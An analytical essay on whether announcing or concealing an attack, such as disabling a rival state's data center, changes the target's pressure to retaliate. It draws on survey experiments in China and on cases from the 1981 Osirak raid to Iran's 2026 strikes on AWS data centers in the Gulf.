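Leaders who don't face free elections can still lose office to rivals in the ruling party or to street protests. In China, leaders have considerable control over whether protests happen. After a NATO airstrike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Beijing encouraged anti-American protests. When a Chinese fighter pilot died in a collision with an American surveillance plane in 2001, the authorities honored him as a martyr but prevented demonstrations, and the two governments defused the crisis. Weiss contrasts the two cases in *China's Self-Defeating Nationalism*, a 2020 essay reprinted in Majalla.

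She argues that Beijing tends to suppress protest when it wants to keep its options open and reassure a foreign government. In 2012, police stopped people who tried to protest after the Philippine navy detained Chinese fishing boats at Scarborough Shoal. In 2014, after rioters in Vietnam killed several Chinese workers, the authorities put down anti-Vietnamese demonstrations. In July 2016, when an international tribunal rejected China's claims in the South China Sea, police reportedly stood outside the Philippine embassy, and no protests followed. If B's government resembles China's, whether it allows protests outside A's embassy could give A an early sign of its intentions.

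A government can also use news coverage to calm a militant public. Frances Yaping Wang studied 19 Chinese diplomatic crises over territory and argues that Beijing sometimes runs a media campaign for this purpose before it adopts a moderate policy. The University of Notre Dame's *Lecture by Frances Yaping Wang* (2018) gives the 2016 tribunal case as her example. A burst of angry headlines looks like preparation for a fight, so if her argument is right, A could mistake B's effort to calm its public for a sign that B was about to strike.

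But a government may also display public anger to gain from it. Chubb (2026), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion, Vividness, and International Crisis Signaling*, reconstructs the Scarborough Shoal crisis, during which Chinese officials kept people off the streets, and reaches a different conclusion from studies that focus on street protest. He argues that a vivid wave of online nationalism drew foreign attention to China's threats, while the state's visible control over it assured the Philippines that China would act only if provoked further. In his view, this helped deter Philippine resistance when China took over the shoal.

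Outsiders therefore have reason to question a government's claim that its people will not let it compromise. Chinese leaders often invoke the feelings of the Chinese people in disputes, and survey evidence is consistent with what they say. In five surveys, Weiss found attitudes more hawkish than dovish, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still. Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific* recommends that Beijing and other governments discuss the role of Chinese public opinion before a crisis and include it in their plans for controlling one.

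The pressure to retaliate may depend on who makes the decision. According to an analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, President Xi Jinping would probably respond to major provocations based on long-term calculations and is unlikely to lash out to satisfy a domestic audience. The analysis describes second-tier officials as much more exposed, because their peers will criticize them if they fail to prevent an embarrassing incident at a sensitive time. The takedown of an important data center would surely reach Xi, but a brief outage at a minor one might be left to lower officials, who have more to fear from looking passive.

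### Tough talk instead of force

Leaders who want to hold back can try to satisfy the public with words. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (Weiss and Dafoe, 2019) reports two survey experiments on China's territorial and maritime disputes, conducted among Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. One used a hypothetical crisis and the other reminded people of recent events. People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, so audience costs, or something close to them, exist in an authoritarian state. But they approved of vague threats, even when these came to nothing. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising future success, and when it recalled China's past humiliations by foreign powers.

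In the earlier invented example, A announced the takedown and B's leaders half believed that the attacks were over. They expected restraint to bring 10 in harm from further attacks and 30 in loss of face, a total of −40, compared with −35 for retaliation. What they tell the public could change how much face they lose.

| What B's leaders say first | Loss of face if they hold back | Value of restraint | Value of retaliation | B's better choice |
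|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only that A was responsible | 30 | −40 | −35 | Retaliate |
| That A will come to regret it | 20 | −30 | −35 | Hold back |
| That B will strike A's data centers within a week | 45 | −55 | −35 | Retaliate |

With these numbers, B's leaders hold back whenever they can keep the loss of face below 25. Expressing vague anger keeps it below that level, while making a specific threat raises it. But A has to tell the two apart. If B says A will regret the attack and A takes this literally, A may prepare for retaliation or strike first.

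Bluster can also constrain a government later. In her 2020 essay, Weiss warned that repeatedly invoking old grievances may strengthen the public's desire to see them avenged, which would leave leaders fewer options in a future crisis. The essay suggests that foreign pressure can produce restraint now but make belligerence more likely years later.

Leaders can offer reasons for restraint as well as substitutes for force. Quek and Johnston (2017), in *Can China Back Down?*, ran a survey experiment in China in 2015 about a hypothetical crisis with Japan. They first measured how much people approved of a leader who made concessions without a special explanation, and compared this baseline with approval when the leader backed down in one of five ways:

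- The leader pledged to use economic sanctions instead of force.
- The leader said that China was a peaceful nation.
- The leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development.
- The leader accepted mediation by the United Nations.
- The leader backed down in the face of American military threats.

Approval was above the baseline in every case except the last, where it fell below, especially among nationalists and hawks. B's leaders could adapt most of these justifications to a takedown. They could impose sanctions on A's technology companies, take the matter to the United Nations, or argue that a wider conflict would put their remaining data centers at risk. A military threat from A would undermine all of these justifications, because citizens would suspect that the real reason was fear. Quek and Johnston conclude that American attempts to force China to back down could make it harder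 for its leaders to do so.

In other experiments in China, summarized on the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page, Kai Quek and Samuel Chan tested how the government might restrain anti-foreign feeling. The government's arguments made people more willing to cooperate with a foreign rival, though they did not always change how people felt. They had less effect on highly patriotic citizens. B's leaders might therefore calm most of the country but not the people most likely to demonstrate.

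Calming the public also does not repair the damage abroad. Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago studied a real dispute between China and Japan through experiments in Japan. When a leader's strategy reduced the public backlash against backing down, people at home also thought that backing down did less harm to the country's reputation, but the strategy generally did not reduce the harm to its reputation abroad. B's leaders may explain their restraint well enough to survive the next election and still worry that A, or some other rival, now thinks they will tolerate a second takedown.

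### Exposed cyberattacks in the Gulf

A cyberattack that becomes public is the closest match to an exposed takedown. In *Saving face in the cyberspace*, Abramson and Baram (2024) used Arabic-language statements and reports to examine how authoritarian governments in the Gulf talked about such attacks. They identified three strategies: playing down the harm ("diminishing"), praising the government's own response ("self-complimenting") and turning attention to the wrongdoing of others ("accusing"). They argue that governments used this language to contain cyber conflicts.

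A Saudi case has elements of the first two. In August 2012, a virus damaged about 30,000 computers at the state oil company, Saudi Aramco. The company said that oil production was unaffected and that it had restored its main services within about two weeks. In December, Saudi officials said that foreign attackers had tried and failed to stop the flow of oil and gas. They declined to name the attackers, although American officials suspected Iran. Saudi citizens thus heard that their own side had defeated a foreign plot, and people demand revenge less strongly when an attack fails than when it succeeds.

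B would find it harder to play down the harm if a data center had gone offline. Aramco could point to tankers still loading, but B's customers could see for themselves whether the service worked. B could still play down the harm if backup sites took over quickly. Governments therefore have a diplomatic as well as a technical reason to spread important services across several places.

Leaks and forgeries cause a second problem, because the government has to deal with the information as well as the intrusion. In May 2017, hackers posted invented remarks by Qatar's ruler on the website of its state news agency. Qatar quickly said the remarks were false, but media in neighboring states kept reporting them, and several governments broke off relations the following month. If A published files taken from the data center to justify the takedown, B might have to defend what it had been doing there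 while still deciding how to respond.

Abramson and Baram analyze what governments said, not whether their citizens believed it. Gulf governments also face less contradiction from the press and opposition parties than a democratic government would. They may have avoided escalation because their statements were persuasive, or because the public had little power to demand retaliation.

A government could go further and retaliate with a cyber operation. The experiments by Leal and Musgrave suggest that this might satisfy many people, since Americans generally preferred to answer a cyberattack in kind. But the reprisal would calm B's public only if B's leaders announced or leaked it, and then A's leaders would face an angry public too. An openly claimed reprisal therefore works best if A's public accepts that the two sides are even.

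### What narrows the choice

B's leaders would usually be able to hold back after one exposed takedown that killed nobody, at least for a while. *On Provocation* describes the pressure from outrage as strong but temporary, so leaders benefit from steps that take time, such as opening an inquiry or calling a meeting of allies. They lose this benefit if they set a public deadline. Visible but limited force may also reduce public anger, as Iran perhaps hoped when it warned of its missile strike on an American base in June 2025. But audience-cost theorists, including Tomz, expect a leader who uses some force and then stops short of the stated goal to lose more support at home than one who only talked.

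A's behavior after the announcement can narrow B's choice further. Fearon argued that two governments can always find some peaceful settlement that both prefer to war, but *A Preference for War* (2024) questions whether leaders always want one. Its evidence suggests that people judge a settlement partly by whether it seems fair, so a leader's popularity sometimes peaks when the two sides split the disputed good equally. Warlike language from a foreign leader makes a compromise look imposed, and a leader may then gain more at home by fighting than by accepting it. If A's president called the takedown a lesson for B, even generous compensation could look like payment for submission.

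A state can also make it easier for an opponent to back down from a public commitment. In *Untying Hands* (2022), Quek found that reassurance and appeals to shared norms reduced public disapproval of backing down and, more surprisingly, so did a counterthreat. That last result is hard to reconcile with the Chinese experiment, in which American threats made concessions less popular. The two experiments posed different situations, and A would be rash to rely on the more convenient finding, that a counterthreat helps. Reassurance is the safer choice, since no result in either experiment counts against it.

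A would also have to let B claim some success. Quek and John Koo studied "win frames", descriptions that let a government present its own retreat as a victory, during the trade war between China and the United States. Some of these frames reduced the damage that de-escalating did to the Chinese government's public standing. But the American government could undermine Beijing's effort by using the same frames, even if the United States was the one backing down. A could tell its citizens that it had removed a danger, and B could tell its citizens that it had forced A to promise never to do this again, but only if A did not publicly deny B's claim. Weiss gave similar advice about the 2016 tribunal ruling, recommending a clear legal rationale and as little publicity as possible. She warned that the more foreigners celebrated China's loss of face, the stronger the pressure on Beijing would be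 to do more than bluster.

After a second takedown, B's leaders would probably lose most of their remaining freedom to hold back. After the first, they could praise their defenses or promise that A would regret it one day. Their citizens would remember both statements when the second came, and the vague promise that had won approval would begin to look like a threat the leaders had failed to carry out.

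## How states responded to quiet and announced attacks

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, and Israel announced the raid the next day. In September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor in the Syrian desert, and Israel did not officially admit it until 2018. Neither Iraq nor Syria retaliated at the time. Comparing the raids comes close to testing whether announcing an attack affects the response, because the attacker, method and kind of target were the same, but Iraq and Syria were in very different positions.

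Two later cases involve cyberattacks, and a third involves an open strike. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged machines that Iran used to enrich uranium. In October 2020, much of Mumbai lost power, and an American company later reported that hackers linked to China had targeted India's power sector. In June 2025, the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites and announced it the same evening.

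| Case | Who knew at first | Who spoke first | What the target said | What the target did | What else may explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Both governments and Washington | Jordanian radio, then Israel | The reactor was for peaceful purposes | Complained to the United Nations, and later sought a bomb in secret | Iraq was at war with Iran |
| Syria, 2007 | Both governments, Washington and London | Syria | The planes had hit nothing, or an unused building | Cleaned up the site | Syria had a secret to hide and was weaker |
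| Stuxnet, 2010 | Only the attackers | Private researchers | The damage was limited | Probably attacked American banks online | Sanctions, killings and other cyberattacks |
| Mumbai, 2020 | Uncertain, since there may have been no attack | Officials of the local state | Human error caused the blackout | Nothing in public | The evidence was weak and a border crisis was easing |
| Iran, 2025 | Everyone | The United States | There would be lasting consequences | Fired missiles at an American base after a warning | Israel had been bombing Iran for nine days |

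### Israel's announced raid on Iraq

Israel had first planned to say as little as possible. The State Department's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facilities* (1981) reports that on the morning after the raid, Israel's deputy defense minister told an American diplomat that Israel would wait until somebody asked about the attack and then play it down. Prime Minister Menachem Begin would issue a statement only if Iraq made one. Iraqi media had not mentioned the raid. People in Baghdad knew Israeli planes had come, but the rumors did not yet include damage to the nuclear site.

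Time's *Attack* reported that Jordan broke the silence when Amman Radio described a joint Israeli-Iranian raid, and that Israel gave its own version only afterward. Israel's statement was so unexpected that journalists at Israel Radio refused for an hour to believe it was genuine. Israelis were due to vote three weeks later, and foreign diplomats suspected that Begin had ordered the raid to win the election, although his party had already taken the lead in a poll.

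The announcement contained much of what advocates of openness recommend. The Israeli government called the reactor a mortal danger (United Nations, *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, 1981). It said it had attacked before the reactor started up because a later attack would have spread radiation over Baghdad, and had chosen a Sunday to spare the foreign experts who worked at the reactor. It also vowed never to let an enemy develop weapons of mass destruction. Iraq therefore knew why Israel had attacked and could expect another raid if it rebuilt the reactor.

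After Israel attacked its reactor, Iraq repeated that the reactor was for research and, eventually, electricity, according to the reference series Country Studies. President Saddam Hussein suggested that other governments give the Arabs a nuclear deterrent against Israel. But he pursued the case at the United Nations, where Iraq accepted a compromise resolution that some of its own officials opposed. Chachko writes in *The Al-Kibar Strike* (2018) that the Security Council unanimously condemned Israel and held that Iraq was entitled to redress, but imposed no sanctions. The United States voted for the resolution and suspended deliveries of fighter jets to Israel. Within days, however, Secretary of State Alexander Haig proposed condemning Israel harshly while limiting its punishment, according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*.

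Saddam's "temperate behavior" struck American intelligence analysts. The CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq*, completed on July 1, 1981, attributed his reaction largely to concern over his war with Iran. He hoped to use Arab anger at Israel to draw Syria and Libya away from Iran. His moderation also won favor in Western Europe and the developing world, which were used to more extreme reactions from Iraq.

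Publicity thus gave Saddam an alternative to fighting. Because Israel had publicly admitted the attack, he could take a grievance that nobody disputed to the Security Council. A government that suffers an unacknowledged attack has to prove its case before it can win sympathy. The theory that publicity forces leaders to retaliate doesn't account for this advantage, though Saddam may have faced less pressure than other leaders because he controlled his press and had little to fear from elections.

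His restraint looks less complete over a longer period. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) uses new Iraqi sources to show that the raid triggered a covert nuclear weapons program where none had existed. The program was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb. Saddam had been interested in nuclear weapons before the raid. Captured recordings and transcripts described in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) show him telling officials in 1978 and 1979 that a nuclear weapon would let the Arabs fight a long conventional war against Israel. The raid therefore seems to have turned an existing ambition into an organized, secret effort.

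During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel, including at least one aimed at the nuclear complex at Dimona. An Iraqi record described that strike as revenge for Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor. Saddam had a more immediate reason to attack, since an Israeli reprisal might have driven Arab countries out of the American-led coalition against him. Even so, whether the 1981 raid counts as an attack without retaliation depends on how long a period is considered.

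### Israel's silent raid on Syria

Israel planned to stay silent about its 2007 air raid on Syria so that Syria would be less likely to retaliate. David Makovsky interviewed about two dozen Israeli and American officials for *The Silent Strike* (2012). They told him that psychologists who had studied President Bashar al-Assad for the Israeli military thought he might not retaliate unless Israel cornered him by publicly claiming credit. Israeli security officials called this leaving him a "zone of denial". Many officials also believed a less conspicuous attack would be less likely to provoke him, so Israel chose a small air raid over a wide one.

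Former US president George W. Bush also wrote in his memoir that Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted to avoid anything that might force Assad to retaliate, NDTV reported in 2013. When Israel admitted the raid, its military gave the same reason, according to DW's *Israel admits bombing Syria 'nuclear site' in 2007* (2018). Chachko concludes from interviews with the leaders of the time that law was hardly the main motive for Israel's silence, although some scholars had suspected that Israel kept quiet because it thought the attack unlawful.

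To keep the raid quiet, Israel briefed Egypt and Jordan and asked their leaders not to comment, and Olmert flew to Moscow to explain the raid to Russia. U.S. Vice President Dick Cheney wanted to expose North Korea's part in building the reactor. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice argued for honoring Israel's request for silence, partly to protect her own talks with North Korea, and the Bush administration kept quiet for seven months.

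Syria, however, made the first announcement. Its state news agency said the next day that Israeli planes had entered Syrian airspace, that air defenses had driven them off, and that the planes had dropped munitions on deserted land. Zisser (2008) suggests in *An Israeli Watershed* that Assad may not have wanted to wait for an Israeli announcement. Syrian officials then changed their account several times. The foreign minister denied that the planes had attacked any target. Assad told the BBC that they had hit an unused military building, and later told a Tunisian newspaper that it was under construction and empty. According to Makovsky, the raid killed at least ten workers.

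Andrew Tabler, an American specialist on Syria who was in Damascus at the time, told Makovsky that people there believed their government and did not think Israel had destroyed a reactor. Assad said Syria had the right to respond, but not necessarily "bomb for bomb". He agreed to indirect peace talks with Israel, which began in February 2008. Historians know of no Syrian reprisal.

Well-informed people had expected Syria to retaliate if the reactor was attacked. Ynet reported that CIA director Michael Hayden was sure Assad would launch an all-out war if American bombers destroyed it. After the Israeli raid, Brookings' *The Lesson of September 6* judged some kind of retaliation "all but certain". World Politics Review's *The Lessons of Israel's 2007 Strike on a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor* credits Israel's public silence with preventing a larger conflict, but the forecasters may simply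 have overestimated Assad's willingness to fight.

Zisser prefers that explanation, arguing that Assad's inaction exposed the weakness behind his threats because he feared a confrontation with Israel and was unwilling to accept the consequences of one. Assad told the BBC that a military response would serve Israel's agenda. No Arab government supported him. Syria had also not responded with force in October 2003, when Israel bombed a Palestinian training camp near Damascus and publicly acknowledged it. The camp was worth far less than a reactor, but the episode shows that Assad could refrain from retaliating against an Israeli attack even without a zone of denial.

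Assad also had reason to keep quiet because Syria had not declared the reactor to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Complaining loudly would have invited inspectors to see what Israel had bombed. Syria refused to let them visit until June 2008, after it had cleaned up the site. This complements the Israeli explanation, since silence was useful to Assad partly because it hid his own violation. A government whose commercial data center was disabled would usually have nothing comparable to hide, but one that had been running a forbidden AI project there might behave much as Assad did.

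The secret came out in stages, which allows a rough check on the theory. Israel's opposition leader, Benjamin Netanyahu, confirmed the raid on television within two weeks, and in April 2008 American officials publicly described the reactor and its destruction. Assad still did nothing, although these disclosures should have put him under new pressure if only ignorance had been holding back demands for revenge. Israel's continued refusal to comment may have limited the pressure on him, as the experiments on implausible denials would suggest, or the moment for retaliation may have passed. He may also never have intended to fight.

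The two raids differed most clearly in how other countries reacted. Chachko notes that the Security Council held no debate in 2007 and that few states condemned the attack. Silence meant they did not have to take a position. A former aide to Olmert told Reuters that Israel had also been protecting its military ties with Turkey, whose territory the planes had crossed. The muted reaction may also reflect that Syria was less popular than Iraq had been in 1981 and that its reactor was undeclared. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Israel sends Middle East a message with Syrian airstrike*, an Egyptian analyst said he thought some Arab governments were pleased.

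### Stuxnet and the attacks on American banks

Iran did not know at first that the Stuxnet malware had attacked it. Centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, were failing at its Natanz plant, but they often break without sabotage. A security company in Belarus found Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread beyond its target, and researchers in several countries gradually worked out its purpose. Private experts made the attack public before either the attackers or Iran did.

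Iranian officials admitted that the malware had infected computers but denied serious damage. In November 2010, President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad conceded that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, but said Iranian experts had since dealt with it. Abramson and Baram found that the Gulf monarchies also played down harm and praised their own defenders.

In June 2012, David Sanger of The New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that the United States and Israel had created Stuxnet and that President Obama had ordered the attacks to continue. What had looked like an accident about two years earlier was now an attack that was covert only in name, though neither government has ever officially acknowledged it. American prosecutors pursued the leak, and James Cartwright, a retired general, pleaded guilty to lying to investigators. Obama later pardoned him.

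Iran probably responded with cyberattacks of its own. According to a US indictment published in 2016, hackers working for companies tied to Iran's Revolutionary Guards flooded the websites of dozens of American financial companies with traffic between late 2011 and mid-2013. Hundreds of thousands of customers could not reach their accounts online. Iran denied involvement, and a group that claimed many of the attacks said it was protesting a video that insulted Islam. But a 2013 US National Security Agency document, which The Intercept later published, cited intercepted communications indicating that the attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear program.

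The virus that wrecked computers at Saudi Aramco in August 2012 may have been part of Iran's response to Stuxnet. But it more closely resembled an attack on Iran's own oil industry that April, so Iran could have been responding to that attack instead.

The timing of the bank attacks offers some support for the idea that exposure raises pressure to retaliate. They began in December 2011 but were sporadic until September 2012, when they became almost weekly, three months after Sanger's report. However, the video also caused protests that September, and Europe had begun an embargo on Iranian oil in July. Assassins had killed several Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010. Iranian leaders had so many grievances by late 2012 that nobody outside their government can say how much Sanger's report added to the pressure.

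Iran retaliated for Stuxnet with cyber operations but not armed force. This fits Sukin and Hedgecock's view that deniable attacks bring milder responses, though Iran also had good reason to avoid a war with the United States whether or not Washington admitted its role. The retaliation harmed bank customers who had no connection to Natanz. If B answered a cyber takedown in kind, it might also choose whatever targets it could reach in A, and A's power companies or hospitals could be easier to reach than its military.

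### The Mumbai power failure

On October 12, 2020, a power failure stopped trains across Mumbai and forced hospitals to use backup generators. Four months earlier, Indian and Chinese soldiers had fought hand to hand on their disputed Himalayan border, and 20 Indians had died. Officials in Maharashtra, the state that includes Mumbai, soon raised the possibility of sabotage.

At the end of February 2021, Recorded Future, an American security company, reported that a group linked to China had targeted ten organizations in India's power sector. The company said it could not substantiate a link between these intrusions and the blackout. The New York Times still covered the report under a headline suggesting that China had sent India a warning. China denied any role.

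Indian officials then contradicted each other. Maharashtra's home minister, Anil Deshmukh, said a preliminary investigation by the state's cyber police pointed to sabotage. The national power minister, R. K. Singh, blamed the blackout on human error. He accepted that hackers had attacked parts of the power system, but said they had not caused the blackout and that his government had no evidence that China was responsible. Deshmukh had less reason to protect the national government's China policy, because parties opposed to that government ran Maharashtra at the time.

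India took no public action in response to the blackout. The simplest explanation is that Singh was right and there was no attack. But if the government suspected one, it had a reason to stay quiet, because Indian and Chinese troops had just pulled back from one of the most dangerous parts of the border. India had already banned dozens of Chinese apps after the fighting, and a new accusation would have created demands for a stronger response.

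Singh spoke more openly in April 2022, when he said that Chinese hackers had twice tried and failed to attack power facilities near the border region of Ladakh. Like the Saudi officials after the Aramco attack, he could present his side as the winner.

The Mumbai case is weak evidence that silence prevents retaliation, because nobody has shown that China caused the blackout. It is better evidence of how an ambiguous outage would unfold. B's national leaders might officially blame an accident, and a provincial politician or a foreign company might contradict them months later. The leaders could still keep to their explanation if the technical evidence remained open to dispute.

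### The announced strikes on Iran in June 2025

The United States openly took responsibility for attacking Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Israel had been bombing Iran since June 13 when American forces struck Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan on the night of June 21, Washington time. President Trump announced the attack on social media once the bombers had left Iranian airspace, and said it was now time for peace. In a televised address, he threatened much larger attacks if Iran did not make peace. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the operation was not meant to change Iran's government, and that Washington was sending Iran private messages as well as public ones.

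Iran's foreign minister promised "everlasting consequences", and on June 23 Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, a large American air base in Qatar. Iran had given warning of the attack, the United States had already moved aircraft away, and nobody was hurt. Iran's Supreme National Security Council pointed out that Iran had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. Trump called the response very weak, thanked Iran for the warning, and a few hours later announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

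Each government could describe this exchange to its own citizens as a success. Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, said Iran had slapped America in the face. Trump said almost all the missiles had failed to get through. The Pentagon later confirmed that one had hit the base. Iran had answered an openly claimed attack with armed force but reduced the danger by giving a warning, as it had after the killing of Qassem Soleimani in 2020.

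So an announced attack does not have to produce a harsh response, though the announcement may have had little to do with Iran's choice. Israel had spent nine days killing Iranian commanders and destroying air defenses and missile launchers, and Iran had an obvious interest in keeping the United States out of the rest of the war. The case also can't be compared with a similar attack kept secret, because no government could have hidden an attack by heavy bombers on three famous sites during a war. Iran also escalated in one sense, by bringing an American base in a third country into the fighting.

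The calm did not last, and within two weeks Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On February 28, 2026, American and Israeli forces began a much larger war with strikes that killed Khamenei and other senior officials, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Iran attacked data centers in the Gulf during the first days of that war. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding in June, but the same month they traded strikes for several days after an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026).

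In early November, mediators were still passing messages between the United States and Iran without a breakthrough, according to Reuters' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue as talks end* (2026). Trump called renewed American attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress in the talks, Salem wrote in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026). A month later the talks had stalled, the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and the two sides were still exchanging strikes.

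The United States and Israel started the 2026 war, so it was not delayed Iranian revenge for 2025. But Iran's restraint at Al Udeid held off another attack for only eight months. Iranian hawks could argue that responding mildly had made a second attack look low-risk. Carson warned of this moral hazard when rivals cover up each other's secret operations, and it seems just as likely when the target of an open attack responds mildly.

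### Why the cases cannot settle the question

Five cases are too few to prove much, and governments don't choose between silence and announcement at random. They tend to choose silence when they most fear retaliation. Israel stayed silent about its 2007 raid on Syria, which bordered Israel and had missiles that could reach all of it. Israel had also fought a damaging war with Syria's ally Hezbollah the year before. Makovsky reports that the defense minister, Ehud Barak, wanted to delay the raid so that the army could prepare for a Syrian response. Israel announced its 1981 raid on Iraq, which was less able to retaliate because it had no border with Israel and was busy fighting Iran.

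This pattern can make silence look harmful even when it helps. Suppose, as an invented example, that governments carry out 200 attacks, 100 of them against dangerous targets that are likely to retaliate. Silence lowers the chance of retaliation from 60 to 40 percent for dangerous targets and from 20 to 10 percent for the others. Attackers stay silent in 90 of the attacks on dangerous targets, but in only 10 of the attacks on the others.

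| | Silent attacks | Followed by retaliation | Announced attacks | Followed by retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous targets | 90 | 36 | 10 | 6 |
| Other targets | 10 | 1 | 90 | 18 |
| Total | 100 | 37 | 100 | 24 |

Silence reduces retaliation by every target, but looking only at the totals would make it seem to increase retaliation by about half. Correcting this mistake requires knowing how dangerous each target seemed to the attacker beforehand, and governments seldom publish such assessments.

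The most successful secret attacks make the problem worse because they never enter the record. If a target mistakes sabotage for a broken machine and nobody corrects the mistake, historians will record the event as an accident. They would have done so with Stuxnet if it had not spread. Suppose that 26 of the 63 silent attacks without retaliation in the example never become known. Historians would then count 37 cases of retaliation among 74 known silent attacks, or 50 percent, when the true figure is 37 percent.

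Missing evidence can also make silence seem better at preventing retaliation than it is. A target may retaliate secretly, and if that stays secret too, the original attack will appear to have drawn no response. Syria, for example, might have retaliated against Israel after the 2007 strike in a way that neither government has disclosed. Historians cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

Much of the evidence about motives comes from people who made the decisions. Makovsky's sources had planned or approved the raid in Syria, and they described a forecast of Assad's reaction that had come true. If war had followed their silence, they might have remembered the forecast differently or denied relying on it. DW suggested that Israel may have acknowledged the raid in 2018 because Olmert was about to publish a memoir. The officials weren't necessarily lying, since the military did prepare for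 war and keep quiet, but only Assad knew whether the silence changed his mind.

Documents from the time can correct such accounts. The 1981 raid has become the standard example of a proudly announced attack, but the State Department's report from the next morning shows that Israel had hoped to play it down. Historians have recordings and transcripts from Saddam's side, which American forces captured in 2003, but nothing comparable from Assad's inner circle in September 2007. Assad's government fell in December 2024, and if its files survived, minutes of a meeting from that month in 2007 could reveal more about the value of silence than the Israeli and American memoirs do.

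## Whether the disabling of a data center could stay secret

B's leaders can avoid public pressure by staying silent, but only while the public doesn't know what A did or while A's denial leaves room for doubt. In 2007, Syria could describe a bombed reactor as an empty building because hardly anyone had heard of the reactor. A large data center may have thousands of customers, and some would notice within minutes if it stopped working.

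Before the public could blame A, it would have to learn that the data center had failed, that somebody had caused the failure, and that A was responsible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public has a 95 percent chance of learning of the failure. If it does, it has a 60 percent chance of learning that somebody caused it, and if it learns that too, a 70 percent chance of learning that A was responsible. The chance of exposure is then 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 40 percent. A could hardly hide the failure, but it wouldn't need to if people thought a technical fault had caused it.

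### Who would notice, and what they could infer

| Observer | What they would notice | What they could not tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Services that fail or slow down | Whether the cause was a fault or an attack |
| Staff and firefighters | Damage, alarms and equipment behaving strangely | Which government, if any, was responsible |
| Grid operators | A sudden drop in demand for electricity | Whether the computers had stopped or switched to backup power |
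| Satellite observers | Smoke, a damaged roof or idle cooling equipment | What happened inside an intact building |
| Investors | Lost revenue and the company's disclosures | The culprit, and perhaps the cause |

Customers may not notice a small takedown. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services, rents computing power to other organizations from regional groups of data centers, each divided into at least three separate zones. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes Mike Chapple, an information technology professor at the University of Notre Dame, as saying that losing a single data center would be relatively unimportant to Amazon because others in the zone could take over. If several failed, the rest might not have enough capacity.

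Customers who notice an outage depend on the company to explain it. On November 11, 2026, AWS services in Tokyo were disrupted for almost six hours. About an hour after its first notice, AWS (2026) wrote on its public status page that it had identified the root cause, but it did not name the cause in its final summary. Nothing suggests sabotage, but if there had been any, customers could not have detected it from what AWS published.

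Grid operators can see a large data center disconnect almost immediately, but they can't tell from the lost demand alone whether its computers have stopped. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia led about 60 data centers to switch to backup supplies at nearly the same time. Demand on the grid fell by roughly 1,500 megawatts, and operators had to act quickly to keep it stable. Outsiders already watch many data centers by satellite. The research group Epoch AI, for example, uses images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power the centers can use. Satellite images could show a burned roof, but a cyberattack might leave no visible damage.

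Investors would learn something from the company's disclosures. American public companies must disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. They must describe its effects but can leave out who was responsible, and the US attorney general can delay the disclosure if it would endanger national security or public safety. If B had a similar rule, a delay could give its leaders a few weeks to think.

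Insurers have a financial reason to look for evidence that a foreign government was responsible, because many policies exclude acts of war. The drug company Merck's insurers attributed the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack to Russia and refused to pay for the damage. Merck fought them in the New Jersey courts for years and won. A similar dispute over a takedown could make evidence against A public long after B's leaders had decided to say nothing.

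### Commercial and closed sites

The disabling of a closed government data center would be easier to keep secret. Its users all work for the government, its staff could go to prison for talking, and it has no shareholders or public status page. B's leaders might be able to hide even the failure itself. But they could not hide the building, since a large AI data center can use as much electricity as a city. Rival intelligence agencies would probably be watching it.

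Secrecy at a closed site would do less to protect B's leaders from hawks in their own government. The officials who lost the service might be generals, and they would want to know why. Weeks pointed out that in autocracies, a leader's key supporters often know what the public doesn't. A closed site may also matter more to B's security than a commercial one, so the few people who knew about the takedown could be unusually determined to respond.

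Many sites fall between the two types. If a company trains a new AI model in a building that serves no outside customers, a failure could delay the project without anyone else noticing. Armed forces also rent space in commercial data centers. According to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the US military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's AI model Claude. The public could see that banking apps had failed after Iran's attacks, but the US military did not disclose whether its own operations had been affected.

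### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 attacks in the Gulf are the best available evidence of how quickly the public learns that an attack disabled a data center. On March 1, the day after American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Iran was firing missiles and drones at countries across the Gulf. At about 4:30 p.m. local time, something hit an AWS data center in the United Arab Emirates.

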